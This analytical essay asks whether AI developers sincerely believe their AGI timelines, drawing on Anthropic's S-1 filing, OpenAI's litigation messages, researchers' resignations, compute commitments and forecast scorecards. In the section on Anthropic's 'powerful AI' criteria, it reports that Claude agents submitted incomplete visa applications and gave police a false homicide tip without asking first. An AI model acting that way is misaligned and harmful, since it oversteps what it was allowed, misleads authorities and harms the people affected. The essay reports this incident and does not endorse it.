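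Suppose Anthropic wrote in an S-1 that it believed powerful AI would arrive by 2028, while its executives privately expected 2035. The statement would be false even if powerful AI arrived in 2027, because it misrepresented what the executives believed. If they sincerely expected 2028 but the company's own researchers had put the chance of arrival by then at 10%, leaving out that estimate might be misleading. The rules therefore cover insincere statements of belief as well as some sincere but badly founded ones, though the latter only where the company knew of facts that undercut them.

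The law against lying to Congress also turns on what the speaker believes, but far fewer people can enforce it.

| Where a developer makes a forecast | Who can go to court | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 for a first share sale | Buyers of the shares | That the company didn't hold the opinion, or left out facts that undercut it |
| Listed company's statement to investors | Shareholders and the SEC | Usually deliberate or reckless deception; the safe harbour blocks many shareholder suits |
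| Sworn testimony to Congress | Federal prosecutors | That the witness wilfully said something they didn't believe |
| Answer to a government consultation | Federal prosecutors | That the company knowingly lied |
| Essay or interview | Usually nobody, unless investors relied on it | Deception of those investors |

An executive who tells a congressional committee that AGI "will" arrive by some date takes a much smaller legal risk than one who signs an S-1 containing the same sentence. Investors who lose money have a reason to sue, and a lawsuit can give them access to a company's internal messages. A senator who has heard a bad forecast can only ask prosecutors to act. The lawyer P.J. Meitl counted only six people convicted of perjury or related offences for lying to Congress between the 1940s and 2007.

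### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October. The company noted on the opening pages that the information was incomplete and might change, and buyers can sue only over the version in effect at the time of sale. Still, its lawyers had to write the filing with those lawsuits in mind.

Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 69,800 words to risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that this concern exists "within our organization", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. These warnings are weaker evidence of sincere belief than they seem. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies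 share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. A company can be sued for leaving out a risk and has little to lose by including one, so it might list a catastrophe that it considers very unlikely.

Officials can give more weight to Anthropic's account of how it works today than to its account of 2028, because the company knows whether its statements about the present are true. It wrote that its models produce a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research", including safety research. This bears directly on timelines, because progress may accelerate sharply if AI can do most AI research, and many short forecasts depend on that acceleration. Anthropic also warned that capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than its ability to build and test matching safety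 measures.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a blogger who follows the industry, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means getting AI systems to build their own successors. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic claims to investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A company would be reckless to tell investors that its business depends on automated research if it thought such research was decades away.

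Anthropic has been more specific in some public statements than in others about when it expects an AI model to fully train its successor. In May 2026 its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A timeline in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates the same step "20XX?". The two are compatible, since someone can think the step is likely by the end of 2028 and still decline to publish a year, but a person who read only the timeline would not learn of Clark's estimate.

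Neither Mills's list of the most striking warnings nor Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways includes a date for powerful AI. Both had good reason to report one, so Anthropic probably didn't give a prominent date, though the 335-page document could contain one they missed. Anthropic had made much more definite statements to officials, such as that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration".

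This looks like the pattern among share analysts, whose recommendations were more optimistic than their earnings forecasts, but legal risk is a simpler explanation. Without a safe harbour, almost any lawyer would delete a date for powerful AI from a filing, whatever the client believed. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

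An official could learn little from such an omission, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose lawyers would remove the date from 95% of filings by companies that believed it and 98% of filings by companies that didn't. If the official initially thought the company was equally likely to be sincere or insincere, a missing date would lower the probability of sincerity from 50% to 49%, and a date left in the filing would raise it to 71%. A missing date therefore doesn't show that Anthropic disbelieved its forecast, but it does suggest that the company was unwilling to risk being wrong in front of investors, which is relevant when it makes an unhedged forecast to a committee.

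Mowshowitz's main complaint is that Anthropic plays down danger in the S-1. He finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, Nolan reports, and a bare statement that AI "could" pose such a risk is compatible with a far lower figure. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic toned down the danger in its most important sales document, which counts against the view that it exaggerates danger to raise money.

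Understating the danger in a filing also carries legal risk. Before Anthropic filed, the news site The State of AI argued that the company would face risks either way. Describing the danger as its own staff do would give plaintiffs and hostile senators material to use against the company. Playing it down would put the company at odds with the public statements of Evan Hubinger, a senior employee who leads its research on keeping AI systems' goals in line with people's. He had just publicly agreed with a colleague's alarming resignation statement.

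### Whether the belief came before the money

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 and published AGI forecasts on his blog. Unlike an S-1, which lawyers edit line by line, the blog had no editor. At the end of 2011 he wrote that he was again leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, at a mean of 2028 and a mode (the single likeliest year) of 2025. The mean was later because his distribution had a long tail of late dates. In an interview that June, he had put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

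Legg had published much the same forecast in 2009, before he co-founded DeepMind. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported sum of more than $500 million, and in 2023 Legg was still giving AGI a 50% chance by 2028. If his shares had shaped his belief, his forecast should have moved earlier after he acquired them, so his record is strong evidence against that explanation. It fits the selection effect much better, since the people who expected AGI within their careers were the most likely to start a company to build it. Interests other than money can also bias a belief. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and a near date made his life's work more important.

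OpenAI's early beliefs became public mainly through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who had co-founded and funded OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its mission, and the two sides released years of private messages. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He gave no date, but he was treating AGI as a practical problem before OpenAI existed, when he had no AI company to promote.

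A July 2017 message from Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, to Musk and Greg Brockman is more useful because it contains a timeline. Sutskever wrote that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years, which put the earliest plausible date between 2023 and 2025. A year earlier, Brockman had told a Senate committee that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away, or 2026 at the earliest. OpenAI therefore predicted AGI sooner in private than in public, the reverse of what one would expect from a company exaggerating to officials.

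Still, private messages can also be sales pitches. Sutskever was writing to OpenAI's most important donor, and in the same message he asked for more staff and an increase from 600 specialised processors to 5,000. But later messages show OpenAI's leaders discussing who would control AGI. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman worried that Musk could end up with absolute power over it. These discussions would have made little sense if they privately thought AGI was a fantasy.

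In a private 2017 diary that the court unsealed, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" This doesn't show that he doubted AGI, since a person can hope both to build it and to become very rich from it. An official who finds one of these motives can't rule out the other.

Musk also had something to gain from claims about AGI. In his first complaint, he asked the court to declare that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was already AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence. He was then building a rival company, xAI. Lawsuits produce selective records, since each side looks for messages that embarrass the other. This one mostly concerned control and money, so any private doubts about timelines may remain in files that neither side had a reason to publish.

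What a developer tells investors can also be compared with what it tells governments. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic told prospective investors in 2023 that companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks, which also pointed to roughly 2025 and 2026. If Anthropic had invented timelines to suit each audience, it would have had little reason to make them match.

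OpenAI's 2019 terms advised investors to regard their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be difficult to know what role money would play after AGI. This was partly a statement against interest, since few companies tell investors to expect nothing back. It may also have worked as advertising, because the warning implied that OpenAI's product would be extraordinary.

The evidence of early belief is weaker for Amodei than for Legg. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls joining the field in 2014 and working on AI's risks from 2016, long before Anthropic. A 2016 research paper confirms that he was working on risks by then, but it concerned accidents in AI systems and gave no date for AGI. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that superintelligence was in sight when Meta was already spending heavily to recruit people who could build it. He may have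 been responding to real progress, but he can't point to an old blog post as evidence of earlier belief, as Legg can.

### People who gave something up

A costly signal is an act that wouldn't be worthwhile unless the person believed what it implies. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is a clear example. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, even though his shares were, by his account, worth about $1.7 million, or 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI abandoned the threat after it became public, but Kokotajlo's decision is still good evidence because he expected to lose the money when he made it.

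Part of Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI was to forecast the future of AI. In Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he told a subcommittee that he had resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely. He put the chance that AI companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. His resignation is most directly evidence that he sincerely distrusted OpenAI. It is also indirect evidence that he believes his forecast, since someone who expects an AI company to build superintelligence soon has much more reason to worry about irresponsible conduct there.

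Kokotajlo now leads a small research nonprofit known for short timelines, so he has a reputation to protect. But he published a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, which makes it unlikely that he adopted his views for the sake of his present job. His estimate is also close to that of Clark, who has a fortune in Anthropic shares and put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the same date at more than 60%. The events they forecast aren't identical, but an executive who was inflating his forecast would probably have given an estimate further from that of a critic who had been willing to give up his own shares.

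In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave. The timing made this more expensive, and employees had an unusually good reason to stay quiet for a few more months. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and hoped for a valuation above $2 trillion, more than double the estimate in May, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*.

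Coxon told Mills that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His resignation is evidence that he sincerely believes AI is powerful and the companies are being careless with it, but it doesn't commit him to any date for AGI. As a researcher, he couldn't have counted on such a large audience, which weakens the cynical explanation that he gave up his shares for fame.

Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Another colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). These employees risked less than Coxon did, because they kept their jobs and Anthropic has long tolerated alarm among its staff. Their remarks may even have helped Anthropic's reputation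 for candour. But a public statement that the company has no plan, made weeks before it sells shares, seems unlikely to have been meant to promote them.

Anthropic gave up government business in 2026. The US military wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because it objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said that he had ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label the following month. Less than a year before the dispute, Anthropic had urged the White House to put AI in every federal office. The refusal shows that Anthropic would give up federal sales over its views about how people should use AI, but a company that expected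 AGI in 2050 could have refused for the same reasons.

### Slowing down and postponing a share sale

Amodei's September 2026 essay calling for slower development has a clearer connection to timelines. He wrote that two things had convinced him, the first being that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. The essay is evidence that he believes progress has become too fast for safety work to keep up.

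Slowing down would require a greater sacrifice than publishing an essay, though. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow its progress only if the rest of the industry does too. About a week after the essay, the company released a more powerful version of its Opus model. At the end of the month, Kokotajlo told senators that the companies hadn't yet meaningfully slowed anything. He proposed a test that outsiders could apply: whether progress towards automating AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI actually slows.

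Anthropic's accounts don't fit well with critics' main rival explanation, that a slowdown would suit companies running short of cash. By Mowshowitz's reckoning, it had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, and its business generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. It has promised to spend much more than that on computing, but a slowdown wouldn't cancel those promises. Mills notes that some of its contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand.

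A slowdown could also appeal to AI companies, whether profitable or struggling, by freeing computing power for them to sell. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development. If an industry-wide agreement cut that share to 10%, as he suggested, each company could sell much of the freed computing power to customers without buying more chips or worrying that a rival would use the pause to overtake it.

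OpenAI's postponed share sale is harder to interpret. The company had law firms working on an offering in early September, before Altman postponed it, citing safety. If that was his real reason, it suggests OpenAI believed its models had become dangerous enough to justify delaying or giving up a great deal of money. But a company that expected a poor price for its shares would also wait.

Someone who sincerely expected AGI soon might also postpone an IPO for selfish reasons. If OpenAI's shares will be worth five times as much once it has AGI, selling them beforehand is a mistake, provided that the company can pay its bills until then. Waiting also meant that Altman didn't have to put his forecasts into an S-1. He could keep telling audiences that AGI was very near without deciding which of those statements he would defend in court. The postponement is therefore weak evidence of sincerity,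 since fear of a weak market or caution about disclosure could also explain it.

### What spending on computing implies

Developers often point to their spending as proof that they believe their forecasts. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, when its revenue was $4.6 billion. The draft S-1 that leaked in September listed $518 billion in future commitments, and Mills puts the total in the October version at $750 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, $750 billion is about eleven years of revenue.

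A large bet doesn't require near-certainty, however. Take a contract that costs $100 billion and brings in $300 billion if powerful AI arrives within three years, but only $40 billion if it doesn't. These numbers are invented. The developer gains $200 billion in the first case and loses $60 billion in the second, so the contract pays if the probability *p* of powerful AI satisfies

200*p* > 60(1 − *p*), or *p* > 23%

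Signing the contract shows that the developer puts the probability above 23%, which doesn't support a claim that powerful AI "will" arrive in that time. If the owners can lose only $30 billion before the company goes bankrupt and its creditors bear the rest, the threshold falls to 13%, and signing is weaker evidence of what the developer believes.

Ordinary demand can also justify the spending without any powerful AI. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter. If it kept growing at that pace for another year, it would reach about $74 billion a quarter, enough to cover $750 billion in two and a half years. A company could plan on that basis without having any opinion about AGI. Microsoft has spent heavily on data centres while its chief executive, Nadella, has dismissed the idea that anyone is close to AGI.

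Limits on what a developer buys can reveal as much about its beliefs as its purchases do. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that buying as much computing power as his most optimistic expectations would justify could ruin Anthropic if growth came even a year late. In the S-1, the company likewise warned that it might pay for expensive equipment it couldn't fully use, while admitting that it had previously bought too little. Someone who takes an early date seriously but is unsure of it would behave this way. This behavior fits Amodei's hedged statements better than it fits the unhedged sentence that Anthropic gave to officials.

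### Why sincerity doesn't settle accuracy

Private messages and costly acts are good evidence of whether executives believe what they say in public, and neither has revealed a mismatch on AGI timelines. Legg made his forecast before his company existed, OpenAI's founders were at least as bold in private as in public, and Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI expecting to lose his shares, still thinks that AI companies may soon automate their own research. This evidence makes it unlikely that the industry deliberately invented its short timelines, though it does not rule out an executive somewhat exaggerating how close AGI is when speaking to a committee.

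Filings, private records and costly acts can help show whether a developer believes its stated timeline, but they are much less useful for telling a sound belief from a motivated one. A founder who has talked himself into an early date will write it in his diary, tell his co-founders and borrow money based on it. In experiments on self-persuasion, people who expected to gain by seeming clever also became more confident in their private estimates, even when they were paid to be accurate, so their private records would have shown no dishonesty.

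Employees who leave AI companies provide a little evidence of sincerity, because their financial interest ends and one can see whether they keep the belief, as Kokotajlo did. But former employees keep their friends, their reputations and years of shared assumptions, and they may have been hired because they already expected AGI soon. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens greed as an explanation but doesn't rule out the wish to have been right, or to be the people who steered the most important technology in history.

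Sutskever's July 2017 message shows that a sincere prediction can be very wrong. In it, he predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. None of the published messages suggests that he doubted this, and OpenAI was paying its own team to work on robots. Three years later robotics was far from solved, and OpenAI soon disbanded the team.

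## How developers' forecasts compare with outcomes and with outsiders' forecasts

An official who accepts that a developer is sincere still needs to know how often its forecasts come true. If developers systematically overstate, the events they predict should tend to arrive late and rarely early, whereas an unbiased forecaster errs about equally in both directions. Forecasts of nearer events allow some check on this before AGI arrives. Such checks measure the whole gap between the probability a developer states (*s*) and the one a disinterested expert would reach (*q*), so they can't separate insincerity from honest error. But an official deciding how far to discount a forecast needs to know only the size of the gap.

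A missed forecast counts more against someone who said an event "will" happen than against someone who said it "could". Suppose someone makes five unrelated forecasts and only one comes true. If the forecaster gave each a 70% chance and those probabilities were accurate, at most one would come true about 3% of the time. The figure rises to 19% for forecasts at 50% and 53% for forecasts at 30%.

### Forecasts with deadlines

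The table lists prominent forecasts in which a developer or its chief executive named a capability and a deadline no later than 2027. They aren't a random sample, because people quote bold forecasts more than cautious ones. Bold forecasts also fail more often, so famous forecasts make developers look less accurate than they are. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an independent scorecard, deliberately covers the "loudest" predictions. By September it listed five of its eleven predictions as settled and four of those as missed, including one each by Altman, Amodei and Musk. It omits the two forecasts in the table that came true.

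| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman: AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Half met: agents arrived, but few companies' output changed |
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Missed across the industry; disputed at Anthropic |
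| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Missed |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open, partly met |
| Altman: systems that can work out novel insights will "likely" arrive | June 2025 | End of 2026 | Met |
| OpenAI: an automated research intern (a goal) | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human | January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open |

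Whether a forecast came true can depend on how it was worded. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, but he didn't say whose code he meant (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In February 2026 he told Patel that this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

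Anthropic's published figures suggest a later date. AI models were writing 80% of Anthropic's code around the middle of 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, and the company's S-1 puts the share above 90% for September. Amodei and the company may have been counting different things, such as lines a model drafts and code engineers accept. But if the published figures are the right ones, even Anthropic reached 90% up to a year late.

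Amodei also told Patel that 90% of lines was "a very weak criterion", and that people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer programmers. The transcript of his forecast supports him, because he said in the same answer that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much companies produce with AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review all the code.

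Altman's forecast about agents is hard to score because he hedged it with "may". The Ledger counts it as a miss. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives it four out of ten and calls it early rather than wrong, citing estimates from the research firm Gartner that 74% of companies were still struggling to get AI beyond trial projects.

His forecast about novel insights was much more accurate, since AI systems solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics in 2026. OpenAI announced in September that it had also met its goal of an automated research intern. It later estimated that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But meeting a goal is easier than making an accurate forecast, because OpenAI could direct its own staff and computing power towards the goal and decide what counted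 as an intern.

When these developers' forecasts were wrong, they were always too early. Musk's errors look the most like hype, because he has postponed his date for AI smarter than any human as each deadline approached. He did the same with self-driving cars, which he predicted were about a year away almost every year from 2015 to 2025. Hassabis, by contrast, moved the end of his range earlier during 2026, from about 2031 to 2029. He would not have needed to do that if he only wanted AGI to seem perpetually close.

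### Anthropic's window for powerful AI

Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and gave its own criteria for what counts as powerful AI.

| Criterion | Systems of December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering | Solve famous open problems in mathematics; no comparable run of discoveries in biology or engineering | Met in mathematics, not in most disciplines |
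| Use every interface available to a person doing digital work | Browse, click, type and submit forms on real websites | Largely met |
| Work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed | Reliable on tasks of a few hours; often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more | Met for hours, partly for days, not for weeks |
| Control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections | Have run experiments in automated laboratories | Met in demonstrations, not in general use |

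OSWorld tests AI computer use with simple tasks on an ordinary computer. The best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude agents had submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website and given Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The agents could evidently operate the websites, but they didn't ask first, as the "highly capable employee" in Anthropic's criterion on working alone would have.

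The usual measure for the criterion on working alone is the "time horizon" calculated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds four times in five on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The best models passed three hours in April 2026. That is far short of weeks of dependable work, though a lower success rate would give a longer horizon. For the criterion on physical equipment, OpenAI connected GPT-5 early in 2026 to an automated laboratory belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where the model designed experiments in making proteins.

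Anthropic's forecast of AGI by early 2027 would be wrong if judged today, mainly because of the words "most disciplines", but it has a few months left. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025 by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, predicted that the forecast would be clearly false by the middle of 2027. It expected the systems of early 2027 to be impressive but more modest, perhaps doubling the speed of research engineering at the leading companies. By November 2026, METR estimated that overall AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That is a bigger effect than doubling engineers' speed, because progress also depends on computing power and good ideas. Sceptics such as Redwood Research may well be right about the deadline, but they too underestimated progress before then.

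Redwood Research also asked what probability Anthropic had in mind. Amodei had partly answered this at the Council on Foreign Relations, four days after Anthropic sent its submission. He said that existing trends would produce models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in "two years, three years, maybe four years", and put his confidence at 70 or 80%. That range runs from March 2027 to March 2029, so it barely overlaps with the window on the company's website. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by the spring of 2027, the website's forecast will have been wrong, but Amodei's could still come true.

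### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026 from AI company leaders, AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), the general public, and himself. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs and Todd joined in August 2025.

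| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, more bullish than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
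| Share of work tasks that people do with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on employment and economic output | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

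Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders mostly overestimated it, though only slightly. Todd concludes that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done "pretty well". An official who ignored the developers and listened to superforecasters would have been further from the truth.

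The forecasts about mathematics are the most striking case. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd himself gave AI only a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and an investor in AI, was one of the few who correctly predicted the outcome, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". A reader who judged the two men's claims only by their interests would have believed Marcus.

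Todd gives two reasons why his forecast was too slow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and like many others he split the difference between the faster trend and the older one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in one period, it should be expected to double again from 10% to 20% in a later period of the same length, but he had expected something closer to 12%.

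Todd's comparison is not controlled, because company leaders make most of their predictions in speeches and interviews, where they choose the subject, whereas panellists answer set questions. The questions also lean towards mathematics, programming and revenue, where AI has advanced fastest. On jobs and economic output, the forecasters who expected little change were right. Todd had argued since March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result supports his view, although he counts his own forecasts among the failures.

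Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI found that their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and nearly 13 points too low on OSWorld. Their forecasts were mostly close, and where they missed by more, they underestimated progress, as Todd describes.

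People with no AI company to finance can also predict faster progress than occurs. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, described superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. On that measure, the scenario was too fast by a third or more, and company leaders' forecasts erred in the same direction. A forecast that proves too early is therefore weak evidence of a financial motive.

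### Current dates inside and outside the companies

By late 2026, some of the shortest timelines came from outside the companies.

| Forecaster | Interest in a near date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Runs research for Alphabet | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Owns part of Anthropic | Powerful AI | Likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two |
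| Clark, May 2026 | Owns part of Anthropic | An AI model fully trains its successor | More than 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Sells no AI, but is known for short timelines | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | As above | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts several times. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In September,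 Kokotajlo told senators there was a 50% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. Six weeks later, he and his colleagues all thought this would probably happen in 2027.

The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at under 4%. METR's estimate is uncertain, and anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would be unsurprising. But when Lifland and colleagues extended recent trends in several ways, they got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

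This agreement between insiders and outsiders is less independent than it looks, because two of those methods use figures from inside the industry: a graph from Anthropic of how much of its research is automated, and employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such self-reports may be too optimistic. If Anthropic's staff overrate their models, outsiders who use their figures will repeat the error even though they have nothing to gain from it. METR's involvement is some protection, because an outside body has at least examined the company's evidence.

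Expert panels' forecasts used to differ much more from the companies' forecasts. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell "far short" of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Expertise in AI didn't explain that gap, because the leaders differed from most AI experts as well as from generalists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, AI experts mostly expected about as much progress as superforecasters did, and somewhat more where the two groups disagreed.

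The survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence also dates from 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. Most respondents doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI. Since the survey, the best FrontierMath score has risen from about 24% to 94%, and AI has solved problems that most researchers expected to outlast their careers. Developers have also changed the approach that respondents were judging by relying much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Amodei told Patel that reinforcement learning improves with scale in the same way as the earlier methods. The respondents may still be right that AGI needs some further idea, but they answered before most of the relevant evidence existed.

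Individual outsiders have been revising their views too. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews predictions she made in January. By early March, her forecast for METR's time horizon was clearly too conservative. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In the summer she decided that this was wrong too, though the case was more ambiguous on a closer look.

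### How honest people can end up far apart

The selection effect can by itself create a wide gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts. Suppose 1,000 equally able and honest researchers each estimate the chance of AGI within ten years, and their answers are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. Those who think AGI is near are keener to work on it, and each researcher's chance of joining a developer equals their estimate, so someone who says 80% has an 80% chance of joining.

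About 500 of them join, with an average estimate of 67%, while those who stay outside average 33%. If the companies then pick leaders in the same way, so that someone who says 80% is twice as likely to become a leader as someone who says 40%, the leaders will average 75%. That is more than double the outsiders' average, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Anthropic's origins fit this pattern. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and the OpenAI colleagues with whom he later founded Anthropic were among the first to recognise the scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020, when leading models were still cheap to train. He told Patel that he gave the idea "50/50" odds in 2019, already much higher than most people would have given it. These recollections are his own, and flattering, but Legg's forecasts from before DeepMind existed are a documented case of the same pattern.

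Selection still gives an official a reason to discount the leaders' forecasts. If the 1,000 researchers disagree only because each has made random errors, their overall average of 50% is the best estimate, and the leaders' 75% is too high even though they are all honest. But if they disagree because some of them understand the technology better, the people who joined may be right. Todd's results support the second explanation to some extent, since the leaders' forecasts were closer to what happened than outsiders' were. They don't rule out the first, because the leaders' forecasts were still too early.

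Outside forecasters are also a self-selected group. People who think AGI is centuries away seldom make a career of forecasting it, which may help explain why the AI Futures Project's dates are as early as any company's.

### From next year's models to AGI

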